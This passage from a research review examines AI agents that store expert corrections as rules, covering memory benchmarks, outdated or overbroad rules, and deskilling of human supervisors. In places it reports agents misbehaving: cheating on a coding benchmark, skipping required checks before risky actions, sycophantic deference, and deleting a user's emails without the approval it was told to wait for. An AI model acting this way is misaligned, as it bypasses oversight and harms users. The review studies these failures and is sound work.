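| Claude Sonnet 5, success rate over all attempts | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once | 40 | not tested | 62 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Claude Sonnet 5 started much higher and reached 1.6 times its baseline with corrections. The gains appeared only after the first attempt, as expected if they came from memory. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

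However, agents that learned from verdicts were more consistent. After solving a task, they solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for agents that received corrections. One likely reason is that verdicts mostly reinforced solutions the agent could find by itself, while corrections also let it solve tasks at the edge of its ability. Even when it was given the correct actions after every failure, Mistral Large never solved 65 of the 97 tasks. An agent with the right answer in memory can still fail to find it, recognise the situation or carry out every step.

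The corrections in this experiment were always right because they came from the benchmark's own solutions. They also arrived immediately and listed the exact actions. An expert's corrections will sometimes be late, incomplete or wrong, and Tablan and colleagues didn't test how the system handles such corrections. They instructed the agent to write each correction as a firm rule without exceptions and never to weaken it later. That makes sense when every correction is right, but it would also turn a wrong correction into a firm rule. The 2.6-fold gain is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do with perfect corrections than of the gain a clinic should expect from its staff's corrections.

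The agents also saw the same 97 tasks again, so they may have just stored the answers instead of learning. Tablan and colleagues argue that they learned, because each conversation was different and the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. But the rules had to include the exact products, amounts and actions from the correct solution. By the end of the first round, the memory already held lessons from dozens of other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as without memory. The experiment therefore shows that agents can get better at handling a recurring situation, but it gives little evidence that a lesson from one task helps with another. DC-Bench tests this better because its requests concern companies that did not appear in the corrections.

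In a second experiment, each model used the rules that the other had written, without adding any. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, above the 24.8% that Sonnet 5 achieved without memory. Sonnet 5's rate rose to 31.4%, although its rules came from a much weaker model. Tablan and colleagues see this as further evidence that the agents weren't just storing answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both models faced the same tasks and a stored answer would help either of them. The result also suggests that an organisation could keep its rules when it changes models.

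### Learning in deployed products

The most detailed first-hand account of such a system in use is IBM's *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026). It describes a memory that the company has built into its assistant CUGA and its automation platform watsonx Orchestrate. The memory learns from the agent's own runs, not from experts' corrections. After each run, a model writes one to three short lessons, and a later step merges those that give the same advice.

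In one recorded case, an agent submitted an expense claim before converting the receipt to a suitable format and had to submit it again. The system stored a rule to convert the receipt first. When another employee's claim came with a different type of image, the agent converted it and submitted the claim only once, avoiding the risk of a duplicate payment. This is only one example, which Jayaram and colleagues present as an illustration.

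The controlled tests gave mixed results. The first evaluation of CUGA found no significant effect, but the team later discovered that a bug had prevented the system from storing anything new. After the fix, task completion on AppWorld rose from 71.0% to 72.4% with GPT-4.1, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and from 87.8% to 93.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash.

The best number of rules to give an agent depended on the model. In tests with a simpler agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 79.8% to 89.3% with all 191 of its rules, but only to 82.7% with a short list of 12. Three quarters of the 191 rules came from a single lesson each, the kind of detail a summary tends to drop. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its rules, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. For the clinic, this suggests keeping the note about one insurer's odd requirement, even if it has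 come up only once, and letting the system determine when to show it.

Lessons that came up often were sometimes wrong. One rule, drawn from many runs, was to stop fetching search results once a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but pages held only 5, so it stopped after the first page. The team corrected the rule by hand, and would not run such a memory unattended without some way to detect wrong or outdated rules.

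OpenAI has an internal agent that does learn from people's corrections, but the company has published less about the effects. Staff ask the agent questions about company data. It stores corrections from earlier conversations and applies them to later requests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*. OpenAI's *Inside our in house data agent* gives an example in which the agent took more than 22 minutes to answer a question without memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with it, because memory allowed it to find the right tables. The example doesn't show how much of the time saved was due to staff corrections or how often the answers were right.

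### Storing rules or retraining the model

An organisation could use the same corrections to train the model further. The main practical differences are these:

| | Stored rules | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low to create, but each task has more text to process | Training and new tests for every update |
| Speed | Can work from the next task | Takes effect after training and testing |
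| Reversibility | Someone can edit or delete one rule | Requires an earlier version of the model or more training |
| Inspection | People can read the rule | The change is spread across the model's weights |

Training has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. Tablan and colleagues point out that it can damage abilities the model already has, and that every update needs new evaluation and safety tests. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about separate versions for individual users, because the assurances from testing the original model may no longer apply. Teams also told Pan and colleagues that an organisation may have to repeat the training when it moves to a newer model. With rules, it can simply give the new model the ones it already has.

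Rules increase the number of tokens an agent uses, because the model processes them again at every step. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 rules increased the tokens used per task by 78%, while a selection of 47 added 27% and kept more than half of the improvement. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which can considerably reduce the cost of including rules. Decision Context used about 25,000 tokens per scenario to write its rules, but then used so much less text than plain retrieval that it made up the difference after about four requests.

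Storing feedback can also reduce the need to revise every answer. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) had models write down lessons from an AI judge's comments on their writing. After two rounds of feedback, these models scored about as well as models that criticised and rewrote every answer, at a lower cost per task. The judge applied a fixed set of criteria, so its feedback was probably more consistent than feedback from several experts would be.

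Reversing a rule is simple if people can find it. Repository owners can review and delete what GitHub's coding assistant has stored, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Stored items also expire after 28 days, as GitHub (2026) said when it launched the feature. Merged rules are harder to reverse, because one rule may combine several people's corrections. At IBM, an early version of the merging step lost the record of how many lessons supported each rule. An organisation that wants to withdraw one person's mistaken correction needs to record which corrections went into each rule.

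The TellOnce results show that an agent doesn't always follow a rule it can read. Training can build a behaviour into the model, so the agent doesn't have to find the right text at the right moment. Training may also work better for judgement that people can show in hundreds of examples but can't state as a rule. None of these studies compared stored rules with training on the same corrections, so it's unclear which would prevent more repeated mistakes. For a clinic that collects a few corrections a week and may need to withdraw some of them, stored rules are much easier to manage.

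## When expert corrections are wrong, conflicting or out of date

An organisation can withdraw a stored rule easily, but only after someone notices that it is wrong. If the billing specialist gives bad advice about one draft, one request may fail. If the harness stores that advice as a rule, the agent applies it to every matching request, including kinds of case the specialist has never seen. The damage is roughly:

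tasks spoiled = matching tasks per week × share for which the rule is wrong × weeks until someone removes it

Suppose the specialist says that patients over 65 don't need proof of physiotherapy, which is true for only one of this insurer's plans. The agent prepares 30 spinal-scan requests a week, including four for patients over 65 on other plans. Rejections take three weeks to arrive, and staff need another week to trace them to the rule. By then, the agent has sent 16 requests without the required proof. Naming the plan in the rule would have prevented all 16 errors, and a review after one week by someone who knew the plans would have limited them to four.

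Errors do more damage when several agents read from the same memory. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, warns that errors in a shared store can spread faster than the checks on each agent can contain them, because every agent trusts the store. It proposes that anything written to shared memory should keep or narrow its original scope, and never silently widen it.

### When the expert is wrong

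Experts sometimes overrule an AI system that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The likely reason is that a person can improve on a stronger system only by recognising which of its answers are wrong, which still applies even though the AI systems in those experiments are now old.

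Trials with doctors have given mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But the researchers had prepared the model's instructions carefully, while the physicians had no special training in using it.

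In a 2025 trial of 92 physicians making decisions about patient care, many of the same researchers found that using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points. Physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

Fixed roles may work better than leaving each doctor to decide when to trust the AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, whose main results appeared in 2026, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the system marked suspicious areas. With this arrangement, screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% with the usual two radiologists, and produced no more false alarms. The trial didn't test the AI alone.

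None of these trials stored the doctors' decisions as rules for later cases. But the results suggest that an organisation should check an expert's correction before making it permanent, especially where the agent alone performs at least as well as the expert.

The agent may not provide that check itself. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents defer too much to what they remember about a user, describes an agent that recommended a product called Atlas while acknowledging that its rival, Boreal, had better numbers. In another case, an agent's memory of the user favoured a popular but doubtful attribution of a quotation to Albert Einstein. The agent mentioned the doubt but still presented Einstein as the main candidate.

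The clinic could instead test a proposed rule on old requests whose outcomes it knows. If the insurer had often demanded proof of physiotherapy from patients over 65, the specialist's rule would fail the test before it did any harm. The test works only for situations that appear in the records.

### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about finished work even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models and by people in their own field without knowing which was which. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. An organisation that stores every expert's corrections should therefore expect some of them to conflict.

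When experts disagree, one solution is to follow the majority. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if they learned the same habits from the same colleagues, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The majority can also outvote the only person who knows about a recent change.

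An organisation can also make one expert responsible for each subject. At the clinic, the billing specialist could decide what the insurer requires, and the physician could decide what is medically accurate. This gives staff someone to ask when a rule looks wrong, but anything that expert overlooks will affect every request. A second expert could review a sample of the rules, particularly those that affect many patients.

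Keeping separate rules for each user, as in Decision Context, suits matters of taste, such as whether a physician wants a short or a detailed summary. The system must then track which user each rule belongs to, because *MemSyco-Bench* found that agents could apply one person's preference to someone else.

Some knowledge should still reach everyone. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested a memory with four compartments: one shared by everyone, one for each user, one for each agent, and one for each pairing of a user with an agent. Removing the shared compartment reduced the benefit of memory the most, from 15.3 to 9.0 points. The compartments for agents and pairings instead kept one agent's lessons away from the others, and kept a user's private context with the agent it was meant for.

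### When standards shift

An expert can also come to disagree with their own earlier corrections. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners to use a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and to reinterpret old ones as they learned what the model tended to do. The study shows that drift happens, but nine participants are too few to show how common it is.

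Because of criteria drift, an expert can't write a complete standard before seeing any of the agent's work, and the earliest corrections may be the least reliable. In the first week, the specialist might reject every letter that lacks exact treatment dates. After 50 drafts, the specialist may realise that a range of dates is enough, while the agent still follows the old rule.

The clinic could detect this by occasionally giving the specialist old drafts to judge again, without showing the earlier verdicts. If the specialist reverses 6 of 20 verdicts, all from "reject" to "accept", the standard has probably relaxed, and the rules from that period need review. Reversals in both directions would suggest that the specialist's judgement varies from day to day. In that case, newer rules may be no better than older ones.

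### When a rule reaches too far

A correction can be right for the case that prompted it and still become a harmful rule. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed this with ordinary, well-meant remarks. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave the same model the note and a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where it should have checked something or asked the user first.

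The table shows this result and three similar ones, each for a model that the notes affected strongly.

| What happened in the earlier session | Later behaviour | Without memory | With the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User waived confirmation for a chore (Sonnet 4.6) | Took a risky action without the needed check | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| User asked for kindness (Sonnet 4.6) | Preferred the user's weaker poem | 21% | 55% |
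| User complained of uncritical feedback (Opus 4.7) | Found flaws in sound arguments | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent updated out-of-date software tests (Opus 4.8) | Cheated on a coding benchmark | 29% | 74% |

The complaint about uncritical feedback is most relevant to experts, who may well tell an agent to be stricter. In that test, all five Claude models became much more likely to criticise sound arguments. Stronger models weren't always safer. Cheating rose most for Opus 4.8, but it barely changed for Fable 5, the strongest model tested.

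Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. One note turned permission for a single chore into a general wish not to be asked before deletions. But agents also overgeneralised when they received the original conversation. In the confirmation experiment, the transcripts led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to take unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of episodes. Notes that looked broader were also not consistently more harmful, so reading through the notes is not a sufficient check.

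These rates come from scenarios that Liang and colleagues designed to expose the problem, and the agent received the memory whether or not it was relevant. A system that supplies rules only when they apply should do better, but it can still supply the wrong one. *Beyond Context Windows* (2026), which studied agents that search for datasets, found that a similar but wrong memory led to worse results than no memory. In traffic data, for example, the words "vehicle type" could bring up a memory about vehicle profiles when the task was about injuries.

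Repeated rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The model had grouped different kinds of puzzles and turned narrow lessons into general ones.

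Newer models that managed their own memory also declined after an early gain. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory. Keeping the original examples avoids some of this loss, because people can check them to see what a rule was meant to cover. For the clinic, that means storing the specialist's exact words and the draft that prompted them with the rule.

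### Repairing a rule or narrowing its use

When a rule causes harm, the rule itself may be wrong, or the agent may have used it in the wrong situation. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system in October to tell these cases apart. In one example, a reviewing agent had learned to keep only the main director when a film listed several. It then applied this rule to a question about a film's composer and rejected the correct answer. Rewriting the rule could have damaged good advice about directors, so the system left the rule's wording unchanged.

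In another example, an agent in a planning puzzle had a rule to drop a ball only when the target location was "reachable and valid". Nothing in the puzzle showed whether a location was valid, and the agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball. The rule itself was faulty, so the system deleted the condition the agent couldn't check.

Each rule in the system comes with conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. To test a rule after a task, the system repeats the task once with only that rule and once with no rules. If the rule lowers the score, a language model checks whether the situation met the rule's conditions. If the situation didn't meet them, the system can add an exception. If it did, the model compares the two attempts and looks for a defect in the rule. The system accepts a repair only if it doesn't lower the score on the same task or on up to three earlier ones. If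 the model finds no clear defect, the wording stays the same. A repaired rule starts on probation, because its past successes came from using the old wording.

Hao and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the conditions and the restriction of rules to particular agents lowered scores by 1.75 points on planning and 1.15 on coding. Accepting repairs without testing them lowered scores by 2.84 points on planning and 1.85 on coding.

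The paper's main reported gains are much larger, at 12.8 points on planning and 13.2 on coding for one group of agents, but the scores without memory came from another paper. When Hao and colleagues ran their own agents without memories, the agents scored 26.4 on planning and 80.8 on coding, compared with 29.2 and 81.6 for the full system. The gain from memory was therefore about 3 points on planning and 1 on coding. With both safeguards switched off, the planning score was 25.4, slightly lower than with no memories. These were single runs with a small model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

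The rules came from the agents' own experience, but the same question applies to an expert's corrections. The clinic would struggle to copy the method because it can't send the insurer two versions of a request to see which succeeds. But it could ask the specialist when a new rule would not apply and store the answer. After a bad result, staff could ask whether the advice was wrong or the case was different before anyone edits the rule.

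The system can add exceptions but never remove them, so an exception that is too broad can permanently prevent a good rule from being used.

### When a rule grows old

A correct rule becomes wrong when the insurer changes its policy. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents notice this kind of change. An agent inherited six one-line memories about a business and could look up the source records of only two before making a decision. One memory warned against reusing a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. Looking up that memory's source would also have shown the newer record.

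Agents looked up that memory's source in about one episode in five and followed the outdated warning in about three in four. They went wrong almost entirely because they didn't look, as all 32 agents that found the newer record by themselves in the main run followed it. When the researcher used one of the two lookups to show agents the right record, the number of decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

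A real system wouldn't know in advance which record to show, but in a related test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action worked about as well. Telling agents the date of the latest record made little difference. Because the scenario was set up so that the outdated warning blocked the most tempting action, these rates don't show how often old rules cause trouble in real use. They suggest that agents readily accept a firm prohibition as settled, and expert corrections often read like firm prohibitions.

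An agent's memory can also hold both the old and new versions of a rule. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions, in which some facts changed. The table shows seven of them, all running on GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Changed facts answered with an old version |
|---|---|---|
| Search through past sessions | 0% | 54% |
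| MemoryOS | 0% | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 35% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 9% |
| Notes managed by the agent | 9% | 6% |
| Running summary | 56% | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 97% | 4% |

Systems that keep everything often retrieve an outdated version, while those that keep rewriting a short memory lose facts that were still true. SimpleMem and the agent's own notes avoided both problems fairly well here, but the result depends on the model, and with the older GPT-4o mini the notes lost 76% of the facts. Replacing the model halfway through also made some of the rewritten memories lose more facts, but searchable stores hardly changed. An organisation that carries its rules over to a new model should therefore test them again.

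These failures are hard to see from the agent's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that agents seldom said they didn't know and more often gave a fluent answer with the wrong value. The agents did worse when they needed a remembered fact to complete a task than when someone asked for it directly.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes keeping replaced entries in an archive but excluding them from current answers. The clinic could then check which policy applied to a request from last March without the agent using that policy today. Giving each rule a review date and a link to the insurer's policy would help staff find outdated rules before the rejections arrive.

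### When a rule drops out of the context

An agent can also lose a rule mid-task. When the context nears its limit, many harnesses replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes it formally. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails without approval. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue explained in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction.

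Instructions about how to work or what to leave alone are especially likely to be lost when a session is compacted into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had given 269 requirements before compaction. About 81% survived. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its unfinished work, but that work doesn't show that the agent was told to wait for approval.

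Repeated compaction does further damage. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small model answered questions about long, AI-generated programming conversations. On questions about lessons from earlier mistakes, its accuracy was 93.0% with the full conversation and 36.3% after three rounds of compaction, each followed by new material. Training the model on the lessons raised accuracy to 74.6%. The study compared training with summaries, so it doesn't show whether training would beat rules kept in a separate store.

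A harness can keep a rule from being lost by storing it outside the conversation and adding it again after each compaction. A permission rule is still safer for an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I approve".

### What developers want to see and control

People can't correct a bad rule if they don't know it exists. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects. Eleven rarely looked at individual memories, and ten typically checked them only when a result went wrong. One opened an agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past runs.

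All 12 wanted to view and edit the memory the agent was using. They also wanted the agent to ask before storing anything and to point out old or conflicting entries. Nine wanted to see which memories the agent would use before it started work. Eleven couldn't tell afterwards whether a given memory had affected the result. One had asked an agent why it ignored an instruction, received an apology and a promise to fix the problem, and saw the same mistake again.

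The researchers built MemoSync to meet these wishes. Before each turn, it proposes new memories, flags conflicts and shows which memories it plans to supply, and the developer can change any of this. Each memory applies to one session, one project or all of the developer's work. If a memory could be useful in another project, MemoSync rewrites it without the old project's details and submits the new version to the developer for approval. While the agent works, it cites the memories it is using, and the developer can stop it. A separate check then reports which memories the agent followed or violated.

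In the main test, 132 people each built parts of two rental websites with a coding agent over four sessions. One group used MemoSync, another had automatic memory, and the third shared an ordinary text file with the agent.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
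| Average number of checks on memory | 70 | 7 | 9 |

When the researchers also counted whether each memory applied in the right places, MemoSync clearly beat the shared file, but its lead over automatic memory became uncertain. Both websites had similar technology and structure, so carrying a rule from one to the other rarely caused trouble. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when rules are applied too broadly.

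Better long-term memory also can't fully explain the higher task scores, because MemoSync was already ahead in the first session. Reviewing the relevant requirements before each turn may have helped people give clearer instructions. The sessions lasted about two hours in total, which was too short for rules to become outdated.

People using MemoSync made many more checks but didn't report a heavier workload. In a week-long trial on their own projects, nine developers valued the reports, and one returned from writing a paper to find a violation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But some developers wanted fewer requests to confirm simple instructions and obvious preferences. Months of such requests could cause approval fatigue.

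### When the agent does better than the expert

Most of these remedies assume that an expert can recognise the better answer, an assumption that becomes less safe as agents overtake experts on some tasks. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), physicians could improve on the answers that models from September 2024 gave to health questions, but not on those from April 2025 models. Other physicians wrote the scoring criteria, so the answers were judged by medical standards.

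If an expert edits an answer that was already better than their own, the edit may reflect only habit. Suppose an agent drafts letters for a specialist who always puts a patient's history before the scan findings, and the agent has found a clearer order. A rule based on the specialist's edits would make every later letter slightly worse, but the agent would appear to improve because the specialist would have less to change. Fewer corrections therefore can't show that the work is getting better.

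The insurer's decisions could settle the question, but slowly. If the specialist's order leads to approval 80% of the time and the agent's order 86%, the clinic would need about 600 requests with each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 requests a week, that would take about 40 weeks, and the insurer might change its policy in the meantime.

Defenders of expert supervision can reply that much of what experts contribute is information the agent lacks. Even a better model can't deduce that letters are in a folder of scanned post, that a patient fears a certain procedure, or that the insurer's new reviewer rejects abbreviations. This fits the results from HiL-Bench, where strong models did badly without such facts, and from Anthropic's coding sessions, where a working grasp of the task was nearly as useful as mastery.

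Goals are different again, because someone has the authority to set them. The physician may prefer to delay a request rather than exaggerate a patient's symptoms, and the clinic may accept more rejections to spare patients an extra appointment. Even if an agent could predict the effects of these choices better than the physician, it would have no right to make them.

The reply is convincing for facts and goals but less convincing for advice about how to do the work. An organisation could therefore record which kind of correction it is storing. "This insurer requires proof of six weeks of physiotherapy" needs an update when the policy changes. "Ask the physician before describing symptoms as severe" should stand until the physician withdraws it. "Put the history first" should be tested again whenever a stronger model arrives, and the expert's preference alone is a poor reason to keep it.

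## Keeping supervisors able to supervise

Someone who checks an agent's work or maintains its rules has to know the work well, and people mostly learn work by doing it. Once the agent does most of the work, its supervisors get less practice, and new staff may never get much.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators then get little practice, so their manual skills fade and their knowledge of the plant, which they seldom use, becomes harder to recall.

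The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Before automation, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds has had no such preparation. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice for months.

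Monitoring an automated system doesn't keep people ready to take over from it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also reports a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

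The clinic's billing specialist learned what this insurer accepts by writing hundreds of ordinary requests and reading the replies. If the specialist now sees only the difficult cases, he or she may forget what an ordinary request looks like and become less able to notice an odd one. A colleague who starts after the clinic adopts the agent never learns what an ordinary request looks like. Both may still write corrections that the agent turns into rules.

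The comparison with a control room is limited because the specialist usually has hours to decide and can look up the policy, while a plant operator may have seconds. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. For most office work, losing knowledge is therefore a bigger worry than losing moment-to-moment awareness.

### When experts follow wrong advice

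Experts who are still in practice can also fail as supervisors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several medical experiments on this bias. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

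An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Warning people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped a little. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so part of the problem may be how people take advice in general.

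These simulations included far more errors than a good system would make, so the percentages don't apply to everyday practice. They also measure deference to the machine rather than lost skill, since most of the radiologists could rate mammograms correctly when the advice was right. Extra practice might restore a lost skill, but someone who defers to the machine may need to form an opinion before seeing its answer.

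### Measured changes in detection

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the screen. It isn't an agent, but the doctor, like an agent's supervisor, works alongside a machine and has to catch what it misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, a processor switched the AI on or off automatically depending on the date, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%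 of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Something besides AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase in workload could have affected the results. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

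The colonoscopies done with AI raise the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups were already used to working with AI.

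The fall also differed between male and female doctors. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Groups that start unusually high often fall back towards the average without any particular cause, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

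A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
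|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate.

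Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish result could therefore reflect a drop in vigilance that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not fall, although general improvement over that time could have masked a decline.

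The evidence from aviation is older and more specific. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This finding only partly fits Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well. It is more worrying for people who supervise agents, because most of their job is diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

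### People who are still learning

A learner who uses AI may never acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, in a trial published by Anthropic. The engineers used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, the software library they needed to build two features. Afterwards they took a quiz. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those who could use AI did worse at explaining concepts, reading code and debugging, and weren't significantly faster. Those who used AI passively did worst. The researchers had encouraged everyone to work as quickly as possible, as many workplaces do, and this may have led people to skip the learning.

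Even brief use of AI can leave people less able to work without it. In randomised experiments with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who lost access to AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes then did worse on arithmetic and reading tasks, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, though people who asked for help may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

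Such experiments can't establish a lasting loss of skill, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out in its review of the research. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be frustrated rather than less able. The review also includes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their later skill.

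The design of AI help seems to affect what people learn. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted AI did better in practice than students who never had it, but worse on a later test without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study covered only six doctors.

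The tutoring result suggests that a new colleague at the clinic could write the request first and then compare it with the agent's draft. This takes longer than approving the draft, so it probably won't happen unless someone sets aside the time.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

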